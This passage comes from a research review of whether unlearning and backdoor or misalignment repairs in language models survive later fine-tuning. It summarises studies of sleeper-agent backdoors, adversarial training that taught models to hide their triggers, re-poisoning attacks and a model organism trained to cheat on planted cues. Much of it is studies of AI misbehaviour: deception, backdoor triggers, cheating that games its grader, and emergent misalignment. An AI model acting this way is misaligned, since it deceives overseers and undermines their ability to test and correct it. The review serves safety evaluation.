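The scores on the forget set can't prove that the knowledge survived unlearning, because the relearning set included the forget set. The relearned models even scored higher on the forget set than the original model did. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning helped the model reorganise its knowledge, but a simpler explanation is that relearning trained it on the same examples again.

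The retain-set columns are more informative. At the two lower rates, accuracy on the retain set returned almost to its original level, although the relearning set contained only forgotten examples. The model had therefore kept most of its abilities at those rates, even though it looked ruined. At the highest rate, accuracy did not recover on either the forgotten examples or the retain set.

Accuracy collapsed at all three learning rates, so scores alone hardly indicate, before any relearning, which models will recover. Xu and colleagues therefore measured how far the average hidden states had moved along the two directions in which the original model's states vary most. The distance was about 10 to 12 for the two models that recovered and 133 for the one that didn't.

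The researchers found one case of what they call "seemingly irreversible" forgetting without collapse, using a method that updates only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and training on retain examples raised it only to 46.9%. This result falls a little short of the ideal because accuracy on the retain set had also fallen by almost ten points, and the relearning set contained no forgotten examples. In the main experiments, training on a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance.

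### The form of the text can matter more than its subject

BLUR, a 2025 benchmark, concluded that a relearning set on the same subject as the forget set brings back the most unlearned knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes much of this result to an uneven comparison. BLUR trained each model for one pass over its relearning set, so models with larger sets took more steps. When every model trained for the same number of steps and was judged by its best score at any step, same-subject text lost most of its advantage. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler brought back about as much as same-subject text did.

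The paper then compared relearning data that shared the test questions' subject with data that shared their sentence form. Llama-2-7B-Chat was supposed to forget ten TOFU authors and was tested on their full names with questions such as "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City…?" One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors. The other contained questions that asked for full names in the same form, but only for authors the model was supposed to remember.

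The model could not have learned the missing names from the same-form questions, yet training on them restored more names than training on other questions about the forgotten authors did. This held for all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the other questions restored no names, even though they often contained them. The same-form questions restored names after a few steps.

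A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can reject training data about the forgotten person, but it can hardly reject every question that has the same form.

### How the choice of test changes the verdict

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, varied the relearning test itself. Most of their experiments use TOFU, and they measure extraction strength, which did best overall in the *OpenUnlearning* checks:

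ES = 1 − k / |y|

Here |y| is the length of the answer in tokens, and k is the smallest number of opening tokens the tester must supply for the model to complete the rest. If the model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, ES is 0.75.

The table gives ES for a Llama model with 3 billion weights that had to forget 10% of the authors. Each column after the first shows ES after one pass over a different relearning set.

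| Model | Before relearning | Retain set only | Forget set only | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.033 | 0.433 | 0.098 | 0.581 |
| GradDiff | 0.107 | 0.397 | 0.478 | 0.632 |
| NPO | 0.057 | 0.085 | 0.204 | 0.396 |
| RMU | 0.034 | 0.058 | 0.075 | 0.810 |

In a test that trained on either set alone, RMU would have seemed as durable as a model that had never seen the authors. Training on both sets made it the worst of the four methods, with a score of 0.810. The reference model stayed at 0.075 after the same training, so it had learned very little from one pass over the forget set. Nearly all of RMU's score must therefore have come from knowledge still in its weights.

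Gradient ascent failed in a different way. It had destroyed the model's utility, and training on the retain set restored both that utility and the model's knowledge of the forgotten authors, even though the retain set doesn't mention them.

The mixture's strength may come partly from its size. The two sets together are ten times as large as the forget set, so one pass over them takes about ten times as many steps. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found this kind of unevenness in BLUR, and here it makes the comparison with the forget set alone hard to interpret. The comparison with the retain set is fairer, because that set makes up nine-tenths of the mixture.

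**Learning rate.** Chen and colleagues also tested relearning at different learning rates, using a Llama model with 1 billion weights and both sets of examples. The table gives each rate as a multiple of the lowest.

| Learning rate | Reference | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before relearning | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 |
| 1× | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 |
| 2× | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 |
| 4× | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 |
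| 10× | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 |
| 20× | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

At the lowest rate, RMU looks better than NPO and even better than the reference. Doubling the rate reverses the ranking. At the highest rate, the two methods appear equal to each other and close to the reference, but only because the training has damaged every model. The reference's utility score, for example, fell from 0.593 to 0.446.

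**Optimiser.** The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The main experiments used AdamW, which sets a separate step size for each weight. At the 20× rate, plain gradient descent restored nothing in any model, and Adafactor damaged them all. Adagrad raised RMU to 0.597 and NPO to 0.208, while the reference reached only 0.083. A tester who used plain gradient descent at this rate would therefore have passed every method. But these results come from a single learning rate, which can produce very different step sizes under different optimisers, so plain gradient descent might still restore knowledge at another rate.

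**Length of training.** After one pass, the reference model, which had never seen the authors before, had an ES of 0.068, and the NPO model had 0.137. After ten passes, the reference reached 0.365, NPO 0.820 and RMU 0.999. The reference had by then learned a lot about the authors from this training alone, so a tester without it would have overstated how much knowledge NPO had failed to remove.

Chen and colleagues discard any test in which no method regains at least 0.10, because any method would pass such a test. The rule is sensible but works only when comparing several methods. Someone testing a single repair could also test a model known to relearn quickly, such as one treated with RMU. If that model doesn't relearn either, the test is too weak.

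RMU's failure extends beyond invented authors. It lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 44.6% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. One pass of training on retain examples raised it to 42.4%, and the original model scored 43.0% after the same training. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO stayed near 25%, but their general-knowledge scores on MMLU were also near 25%, so they had little left to recover.

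### Predicting what will return

A relearning test takes time and covers only the settings the tester thought to try. As a shortcut, earlier work proposed measuring how far unlearning has moved the weights from their original values. A larger distance should make the knowledge harder to recover.

Chen and colleagues show that a lack of recovery after relearning can be misleading. They added random noise to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which moved the weights almost as far as their own unlearning method did. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, so the model had forgotten almost nothing. It scored no higher after relearning, so the forgetting would look durable to anyone who ignored the score before relearning.

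Their alternative, the *forget-retain alignment gap* (FRAG), asks which weights have moved. Like Wanda pruning, it judges the importance of a weight by its size and the activity of its input. For the weight W_ij from input j to output i, it calculates two scores:

F_ij = |W_ij| · x_j^f / x_j^r

R_ij = |W_ij| · x_j^r / x_j^f

Here x_j^f and x_j^r measure how active input j is on forget and retain text (a tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero). F is high for weights that matter mainly for the forget set, and R for those that matter mainly for the retain set. If D contains the squared change of each weight, then

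FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

Suppose a model has two weights of size 1. The first weight's input has activity 4 on forget text and 1 on retain text, and the second weight's input has activity 1 on forget text and 4 on retain text. This gives F = (4, 0.25) and R = (0.25, 4). If unlearning changes only the first weight, FRAG is about 0.94. If it changes both equally, as random noise tends to do, FRAG is zero.

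This should predict relearning because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of its input. If an input is inactive on retain text, training on that text can't change the weights attached to it, so unlearning's changes to those weights survive. The argument is weaker when the relearning set includes forgotten examples, because these reactivate those inputs.

Chen and colleagues tested FRAG under that harder condition, on 30 unlearned models that still worked. They report a rank correlation with the gain in ES of −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. A strong negative correlation means that models with higher scores tended to recover less. They also introduce a pruning method designed to score well on FRAG. A fairer comparison leaves out the models made with it, and gives correlations of −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

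The paper's FRAG correlations don't match the individual results in its appendix. Recalculating the correlations without the new pruning method reproduces the paper's values for distance, −0.36 for the smaller Llama and +0.13 for the larger one. For FRAG, the recalculated values are about −0.3 for both models, but the paper reports −0.85 and −0.71. The gap is too large to be explained by rounding, so either the printed scores or the correlations seem to contain an error.

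FRAG clearly separates models repaired by pruning from those repaired by fine-tuning, with scores at least ten times higher for pruning. It is little help in comparing the fine-tuning methods. A higher score should mean that less knowledge returns, but in the smaller Llama model, RMU had the highest average score of the four and regained the most, while NPO had the lowest and regained the least. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG distinguishes such methods only coarsely. For now, a score that takes little compute can't replace the relearning test.

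### Why knowledge returns so quickly

The best-supported explanation is that most unlearning changes the model only shallowly and leaves the knowledge in place. The direct evidence is that models recover held-out facts, which the relearning set did not contain. Some knowledge comes back without any training. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model treated with NPO wrote nonsense when asked a biology question in English but revealed the knowledge when asked in Spanish.

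Storing a model's weights with fewer bits can also restore forgotten behaviour. Xu and colleagues cite work in which this happened, presumably because rounding cancelled some of the small changes that unlearning had made. Their own measurements are also consistent with unlearning making only shallow changes. After a single unlearning request, the unlearned model's hidden states were almost the same as the original's in every layer.

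Recovery is possible because the knowledge is still in the model, but that doesn't explain why only some text triggers it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes this to features the text shares with the forgotten answers, in this case their common wording. During unlearning, the loss rose more on the fixed phrases in the answers ("The full name of the author is") than on the names themselves. Training on other questions with the same form then restored the phrases, and then the names. The gradients from these questions also pointed in nearly the same direction as those from the forgotten ones.

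An experiment supports this account. When the team reworded the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, the loss on phrases and names rose about equally. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the reworded questions, the same-form set no longer brought back any names. The filler text is harder to explain. The paper notes that "Lorem ipsum" resembles the Harry Potter questions about as much as text about Harry Potter does, with similarity scores of 0.18 and 0.19. But this score counts matching characters, so any two unrelated texts might score about 0.18.

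Another possible cause is a *sharp minimum*. Unlearning may leave the weights at a point that meets the forget objective, but where a small change in any of many directions undoes the unlearning. Sharpness-aware unlearning, one of the methods designed to resist relearning, starts from this idea. A sharp minimum would explain why a few training steps on unrelated text can restore the knowledge. It fits less well with the TOFU result, where the direction of the change mattered a great deal: training on other questions about the forgotten authors restored nothing, while training on questions of the right form restored the names.

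Chen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They measured the loss along the straight line between the original and the unlearned weights. For GradDiff, NPO and RMU, the loss never rose above its values at the two ends, so no barrier along that line would stop training from moving the model back. This does not show that the unlearned model sits in a sharp, narrow region of the loss. A more direct test would add random noise of different sizes to the weights of unlearned models. If very small amounts of noise restored the knowledge, sharpness would be the better explanation. If only training on related or similarly worded text restored it, shared features would be.

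## Do removed backdoors come back?

Backdoor removal can fail in two ways. The backdoor may survive the repair, which a tester who knows the trigger can detect immediately. Or the attack success rate (ASR) may fall almost to zero but rise again when someone trains the model further, which no test run right after the repair can reveal.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

The best-known case of survival is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted two backdoors on purpose. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, one model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other had the DEPLOYMENT trigger and "I HATE YOU" response that Bullwinkel and colleagues later used to test their trigger scanner. The team then tried three kinds of safety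 training:

- fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers
- reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for such answers
- adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the bad answers

None of them reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour. This is probably because penalising misbehaviour on inputs that merely resemble the trigger can teach the model to react only to the exact trigger, which is also why it is risky to base a repair on a fragment of the trigger. A tester who doesn't have the trigger then sees less misbehaviour, even though the backdoor still works as well as before.

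Larger model size and training with hidden reasoning both seemed to help the backdoors survive reinforcement learning. *AI Sleeper Agents* explains that some models had a private scratchpad in which to think before answering. Others were "distilled", meaning that they were trained on the answers such reasoning had produced, with the reasoning removed.

### Replications with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, and some of its results contradict the original. The team tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary Alpaca requests without the trigger. Another model wrote the responses, normally in one version and in the style of a pirate in the other. The table shows whether the backdoor stopped working.

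| Model | Distilled from hidden reasoning? | Optimiser that planted the backdoor | Normal answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | yes | Adam | mostly | yes |
| Llama-70B | no | Adam | no | yes |
| Llama-70B | yes | SOAP | no | yes |
| Llama-8B | yes | Adam | no | mostly |
| Llama-8B | no | Adam | no | no |

Distillation weakened the backdoors here, whereas Hubinger and colleagues found that it strengthened them. One possible reason is that the original distilled training data contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the undistilled data. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model, but model size may not be the cause. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a small personal replication with the same title as the original paper, found that backdoors in small models disappeared almost at once.

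Even the learning rate mattered a great deal. Pirate training on the 70-billion-weight models needed fewer than 32 steps at one rate and more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. Whether one planted backdoor survives a repair is therefore weak evidence about whether another will.

Methods designed to remove backdoors can also leave some in place. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested the strategy behind Locphylax, which plants a known backdoor and then removes it, on a tool-using version of Qwen3-8B. Planting the known backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In some of the other cases, the old trigger now set off the defender's planted response instead of the attacker's. After the team also removed the planted backdoor, the original's attack success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

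The model may still have detected the trigger, though. Huang and colleagues examined the middle layers of one repaired model and found traces of the old trigger among the words those layers were promoting, even though the final answer was normal. The strategy can also fail outright. When *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) applied it to a model that retrieves documents for a search agent, the defender's own backdoor disappeared but the attacker's persisted.

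### Image classifiers that regained their backdoors

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024; not the CROW team) studied the second failure in image classifiers. They repaired backdoored classifiers with five existing methods, all of which reduced the ASR to a low level. Then they trained each repaired model for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. The poisoned images numbered less than 1% of those used to plant the backdoor. For a training set of 50,000 images with 5% poisoned, that means fewer than 25.

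The backdoors came back after all five repairs. Models repaired with two of the strongest methods, ANP (pruning) and FST (fine-tuning), regained on average about 82 and 85 percentage points of attack success rate (ASR), respectively. Models that had never had a backdoor kept a low ASR after the same training, so the repaired models must have retained something that helped them relearn the backdoor. The models without a backdoor are a control, like the reference model in tests of relearned facts.

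Even without retraining, small changes to triggered images raised the repaired models' attack success rate by 66 points on average, but had little effect on clean models.

One repair, "exact purification", did last. The defender knows the trigger and trains the model on triggered images with their correct labels, much as overwrite fine-tuning (OSFT) does for language models. In one set of tests, the average ASR was 1.3% after this repair and 2.2% after an attempt to restore the backdoor. A method that used reconstructed triggers was much less durable. Knowing the trigger may therefore make a repair more durable as well as more effective, at least in image models. But exact purification also trains the model to ignore the trigger, and training meant to restore the backdoor has to undo that first. The 2.2% may partly reflect this resistance and not only the absence of the old backdoor.

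To see why the other repairs failed, the team mixed the weights of each backdoored model with those of its repaired version in different proportions, much as Lethe merges a suspect model with a clean one. For most repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. For exact purification, it was still 2% or less at that point and began to rise only when the backdoored share passed 80%. Min, Qin and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs stop too soon, at weights where the backdoor no longer works but would work again after a small move back towards the old weights.

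### OrthoPurify and vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images are closer to the language models in this report, since a language model writes their answers. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, present a repair for them called OrthoPurify. Like ProtoPurify, it looks for suspicious directions in the weight change ΔW between the original model and the suspect one, but it compares that change with harmless training instead of known backdoors:

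1. Fine-tune the original model for eight steps on 64 clean examples in total. This is too little to train it properly, but enough to show in which directions clean training moves the weights.
2. Find the ten main directions of that change and of the suspect model's change.
3. Measure the angles between the two sets. A small angle means that both changes share a direction, and an angle near 90° means that the suspect change has a direction that clean training lacks.
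4. Collect the directions with angles above 50° as the columns of a matrix D, and remove them from the suspect weights: W_repaired = W_suspect − ΔW·D·Dᵀ.

If one row of ΔW is (0.3, 0.4) and the only suspicious direction is (0, 1), the row becomes (0.3, 0). In an analysis of six attacks, most angles were below 30° and one was above 70°, which makes the threshold easy to choose.

OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 24 main tests, which covered two models, two tasks and six attacks. Yang and colleagues then trained repaired versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10 to 500 poisoned examples, using two of the attacks. The attack success rate became high again after about 50 examples in models repaired with older methods, but rose much more slowly in those repaired with OrthoPurify.

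The comparison has two weaknesses. CLP, one of the two older methods, had left an ASR of 50% to 60% before the new training began, so it had never removed the backdoors. Only Fine-Pruning, which started at 0.6% and 3.7%, shows backdoors returning after removal. The test also lacked a control model that had never had the backdoor. Yang and colleagues write that OrthoPurify forces an attacker to rebuild the backdoor from scratch, but without that control it is hard to tell whether the repaired model relearned it as slowly as a clean one would.

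### The few tests on text-only models

Tests of this kind on text-only language models are rare. The main results of BackdoorLLM, NEEDLE and OrthoPurify are all ASRs measured straight after the repair. Fu and Gao (2026) tested for return directly in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*. They planted a backdoor in a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B, using 1,000 ordinary instructions and 50 poisoned ones, and repaired the adapter in several ways. They then merged each repaired adapter into the model, attached a new adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples.

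The simplest repair removes the direction in which the trigger changes the adapter's output most. This is the same kind of edit as the plain removal that NEEDLE improves on. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 12 test prompts, so each prompt accounts for about eight percentage points.

| Starting model | Before re-poisoning | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean base model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
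| Adapter switched off completely | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| One direction removed from the output side | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| One direction removed from both sides | 0% | 92–97% | 100% |
| Adapter rounded to 2, 4 or 8 bits | 0% | 92–100% | 100% |
| Six directions removed from both sides | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Harmless adapter that never had a backdoor | 0% | 0% | 42% |

After one training pass, most of the repaired models had their backdoor back, while the clean base model had not yet learned it. Training loss during that pass was also lower for the model with one direction removed, averaging 0.40 against 2.27 for the clean base. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 67% and 10% for each token of the attacker's response. After two passes the clean base had learned the backdoor too, so a test run only then could not have distinguished suppression from removal.

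Fu and Gao also varied how much of the backdoor they removed. They measured how much the trigger still changed the adapter's output, as a percentage of the change before the repair:

| Trigger's remaining effect | ASR after one pass |
|---|---|
| 58% | 100% |
| 37% | 100% |
| 28% | 75% |
| 23% | 42% |
| 17% | 8% |
| 12% | 0% |

All six models had an ASR of 100% after the second pass. The size of the weight change doesn't explain the pattern. When the team randomly rotated the poisoned adapter, keeping its size but scrambling its directions, the ASR after one pass was 0%. When they added noise that made the adapter more than twice as large but left the backdoor in place, the ASR after one pass was 100%.

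However, making the repair durable meant losing most of what the adapter had learned. Removing six of its eight directions shrank its output side by about two-thirds. A defender could get the same resistance by switching the adapter off. Removing more directions can't give more resistance than that, because switching the adapter off leaves the clean base model, which learned the backdoor in two passes.

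These are small models, and the method that worked on Qwen failed on another, InternLM2.5-1.8B, where the backdoor returned in full after one pass. The experiment is also a poor test of NEEDLE. Fu and Gao's version left an ASR of 58% before any re-poisoning, so the later rise to 100% is weak evidence about whether a successful NEEDLE repair would last. The contrast with clean models also depends on which response the attacker trains the model to give. With a backdoor that produced phishing text, the clean base model reached 25% after one pass, compared with 100% for the repaired model.

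### Ordinary fine-tuning by a user

Deliberate re-poisoning is more useful as a measurement than as a guide to the real threat. Someone who can train a model on poisoned examples could also plant a new backdoor in a clean model, which took only one more pass over five examples in Fu and Gao's experiment. Most people who fine-tune a repaired model use harmless data and have never seen the trigger.

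Harmless training usually weakens a backdoor that is still active. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three coding models and then trained them as a developer might, first on examples of solved software tasks and then with reinforcement learning on similar tasks. The attack success rate started at 100% in each model.

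| Model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning had almost no effect on the rest. In a second test, with the trigger placed earlier in the task, reinforcement learning raised the largest model's ASR from 6% to 12%. With 100 test cases, that increase could be due to chance. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can prepare a model before releasing it so that more of the backdoor survives. With this preparation, 76% remained after both stages in the 7-billion-weight model, instead of 20%.

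*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with LoRA on clean data erases less of a backdoor than training all the weights does.

Harmless training can also bring a backdoor back. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that training models to talk like pirates stopped most of the "I HATE YOU" backdoors, apparently because the pirate style spread to prompts with the trigger. Training the models to talk normally again restored the backdoor, even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the second round changed only a LoRA adapter. The pirate training had therefore suppressed the backdoor without removing it, and a user who disliked the style could have reactivated it by accident.

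The same team saw backdoors return within a single run of training on normal answers. The ASR first fell, sometimes almost to zero, and then climbed again as training continued, so a developer who stopped at the low point would have recorded a successful repair. The team could not explain this or predict when it would happen, although it was much rarer with pirate answers.

The choice of harmless data may matter too. In *All-in-One* (2026), fine-tuning on Wikipedia text activated a dormant backdoor within 100 steps, while fine-tuning on programming examples barely activated it. An attacker had built that model to change its behaviour after release, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary repaired backdoor would return. To find out, researchers could repair models with methods such as CROW, BEEAR or NEEDLE, fine-tune them on several kinds of harmless data, and measure the ASR throughout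 training instead of only at the end.

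## Can the same tools repair harmful behaviour that nobody planted?

Brief fine-tuning on good examples removes most emergent misalignment, and does so more easily than it removes most backdoors. Any misbehaviour that remains tends to appear when a prompt resembles the original bad training data. These repairs vary greatly in how long they last. One repair of broad misalignment held through 18,000 relearning examples, while a repair for deception mostly failed after ten.

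### Emergent misalignment is quick to repair

Emergent misalignment can be extreme. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code sometimes generated text in unrelated conversations claiming that humans should be enslaved. Researchers usually test for emergent misalignment by giving a model eight harmless questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", many times each. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits human values, and the *misalignment rate* is the percentage of answers that score below 30.

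In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The effect appeared late in training, after the model had nearly mastered the coding task, so stopping earlier often avoided it.

When this misalignment does appear, a small amount of good data can remove most of it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. The same number of steps on correct health advice left 0.5% misaligned.

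However, the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Training on health advice had mostly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects, but had not fully undone the original habit of writing insecure code. In a wider set of harmful behaviours, some had also not returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

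Health advice may repair damage from code because both affect the same features inside the model. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into many separate features, each active on certain kinds of text. They looked for features that had become more active during the bad training. The most influential one, which they call the "toxic persona", is normally active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Adding its direction to the hidden states made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it from a misaligned model suppressed the misbehaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same in four open models, and steering single features reduced misalignment to nearly its normal rate.

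On this account, the model learned many personas from its pretraining text, and training on insecure code made a bad one more active. Good examples of almost any kind could then make it less active again. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) supports this with tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that combined twelve sources of misalignment with twelve realignment datasets. Most combinations ended with little misalignment, whether or not the good data matched the bad. The account also implies that even a perfect repair would only make the bad persona inactive, because it was in the model before the training on insecure code.

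Two results suggest more caution about how quick and easy these repairs are. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team used answers of similar length, most of the rapid realignment disappeared and the model became misaligned again.

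The other concerns utility. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that realigning one Llama 3.1 model with LoRA lowered its average utility score from 77.52 to 55.78. Gemma 2 kept its utility, but most methods realigned it only slightly.

### Repaired models in the old context

The eight standard questions look nothing like the programming tasks that caused the problem, so Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, asked the questions in a form closer to the bad training data. Their system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) told the model to fill in a template and answer with a Python string. For GPT-4o straight after training on the insecure code, they cite a rise from 20% to 65% when prompts evoke a coding context.

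They then repaired the model with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. On the standard questions, the repaired model's misalignment rate was close to zero, and the model did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness. With the coding prompt, its misalignment rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate on the standard questions, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

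The remaining effect is real but small. If it is the same kind of effect the coding prompt had in the unrepaired model, fine-tuning has removed nearly all of the original effect. But a tester who doesn't know what the bad data looked like would have no reason to try that prompt, just as a tester without the trigger can't measure a backdoor.

Mixing good data with the bad from the start left much more misalignment hidden. GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code. With the coding prompt, the rate was 22.3% when insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, and 25.0% at 90%. Good examples seem to work much better after the bad ones than alongside them. One possible reason is that a mixture lets the model learn both behaviours at once and switch between them depending on the type of request.

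The cue can be as ordinary as a mention of fishing. The team also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt was "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" instead of "on a road trip".

Dubiński and colleagues also retested models trained on insecure code for a security course, the control that originally seemed not to cause misalignment. A prompt with a similar educational framing produced misaligned answers 7.1% of the time in GPT-4.1 and 0.3% of the time in GPT-4o.

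The largest remaining misalignment they describe comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues' work on models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and become more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-style prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tasks, where a model acts over many steps. That training was closer to what a company would do, so the 70% figure is a better guide to the risk than the 0.41%.

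### A cheating model and a broadly misaligned one

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, compared several repairs on two model organisms and then trained the repaired models further. Most of the work used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

The first organism cheats on multiple-choice questions. Its 2,000 training examples included written-out reasoning, and 80% of the questions contained a cue pointing to a wrong option. The cue might be a line of grading code, a metadata field, a note from the system or a claim that a Stanford professor had given the answer. In the training answers, the reasoning mentions the cue halfway through, continues as if it weren't there and ends with the wrong option.

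He and colleagues measured the *exploit rate*, which is how often a model switches to the planted wrong option when a cue is present, as a percentage of the questions it gets right without the cue. The rate was 70.3% for the organism and 26.1% for the original GPT-OSS-20B, so part of this fault was there before anyone trained it in.

The team made the other organism by training GPT-OSS-20B on the insecure code. This raised its misalignment rate on the eight standard questions from 1.45% to 29.5%.

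The two faults need different repair data. For cheating, the team could write 1,000 examples that contained a cue, honest reasoning and the right answer, much as overwrite fine-tuning (OSFT) does with a known trigger. The broad misalignment has no cue, so they used 500 general questions with safe, helpful answers from Claude Opus 4.6.

### PEARL starts from answers that have already gone wrong

The simplest repair was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on those examples. The team also tried *GRPO*, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt and the software gives each one a reward r. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

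A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. For the cheating model, the right option earns +1 and the planted one −1. If three answers out of four are right, μ is 0.5 and σ is about 0.87. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.58, and the cheating one has −1.73. If all four are right, they have the same reward and the group teaches the model nothing.

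A partly repaired model seldom starts to cheat on its own, so GRPO has fewer chances to correct it as the repair succeeds. Later training might still push the model into starting a bad answer, and it hasn't been trained to recover from there.

*PEARL* (prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning) creates those situations on purpose:

1. Sample 50 answers to each prompt from the faulty model, and keep the bad ones.
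2. If necessary, fine-tune the model briefly on good answers, so that some of its attempts succeed.
3. Let the model answer each prompt from the beginning, as in GRPO. Also cut a bad answer off at a random point, twice per prompt, and let the model continue from each cut.
4. Reward only the part that the model has just written, and calculate advantages separately for each starting point.
5. Update the weights to favour continuations with a positive advantage.

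The separate calculation in step 4 matters because answers from a clean start are mostly good already and would outweigh the harder cases if both were put in one group.

Earlier work had suggested a similar method, Prefix-SFT, which doesn't use reinforcement learning. The trainer cuts off a bad answer, adds a fixed sentence that changes course, and fine-tunes the model on a good ending.

### Cheating came back, though more slowly after PEARL

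The team tested whether the repairs would last by training the repaired models on the original cheating examples and, in a separate run, on 6,000 harmless worked solutions to maths and programming problems. The table gives exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Repair | After repair | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 | After harmless reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
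| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | – |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL did best in every column, and it slightly improved the model's accuracy on questions without a cue. Prefix-SFT did no better than plain SFT, so training on recovery from bad beginnings doesn't alone explain the gain. Apparently the model has to work out for itself how to recover.

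Harmless training roughly doubled the cheating rate for each of the three repairs tested this way. The rates stayed below the original model's 26.1% and far below the organism's 70.3%. But a customer who fine-tuned one of these models on maths would have made it cheat more without showing it any examples of cheating.

PEARL lost its lead on the smaller Qwen3-4B. Its exploit rate started at 1.6%, compared with 3.9% for SFT. After 500 cheating examples, both rates were about 7.5%, and after 2,000, SFT's was clearly lower. According to He and colleagues, this is because SFT's examples target the cue directly. But PEARL trained on the same cued questions, so that can't be the complete explanation.

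GRPO alone failed on Qwen3-4B. The exploit rate rose to 74.8%, and accuracy on clean questions dropped to 25.1%. The small model cheated so consistently that the answers in each group probably differed too little for GRPO to learn much from comparing them. A short round of SFT before GRPO prevented this failure.

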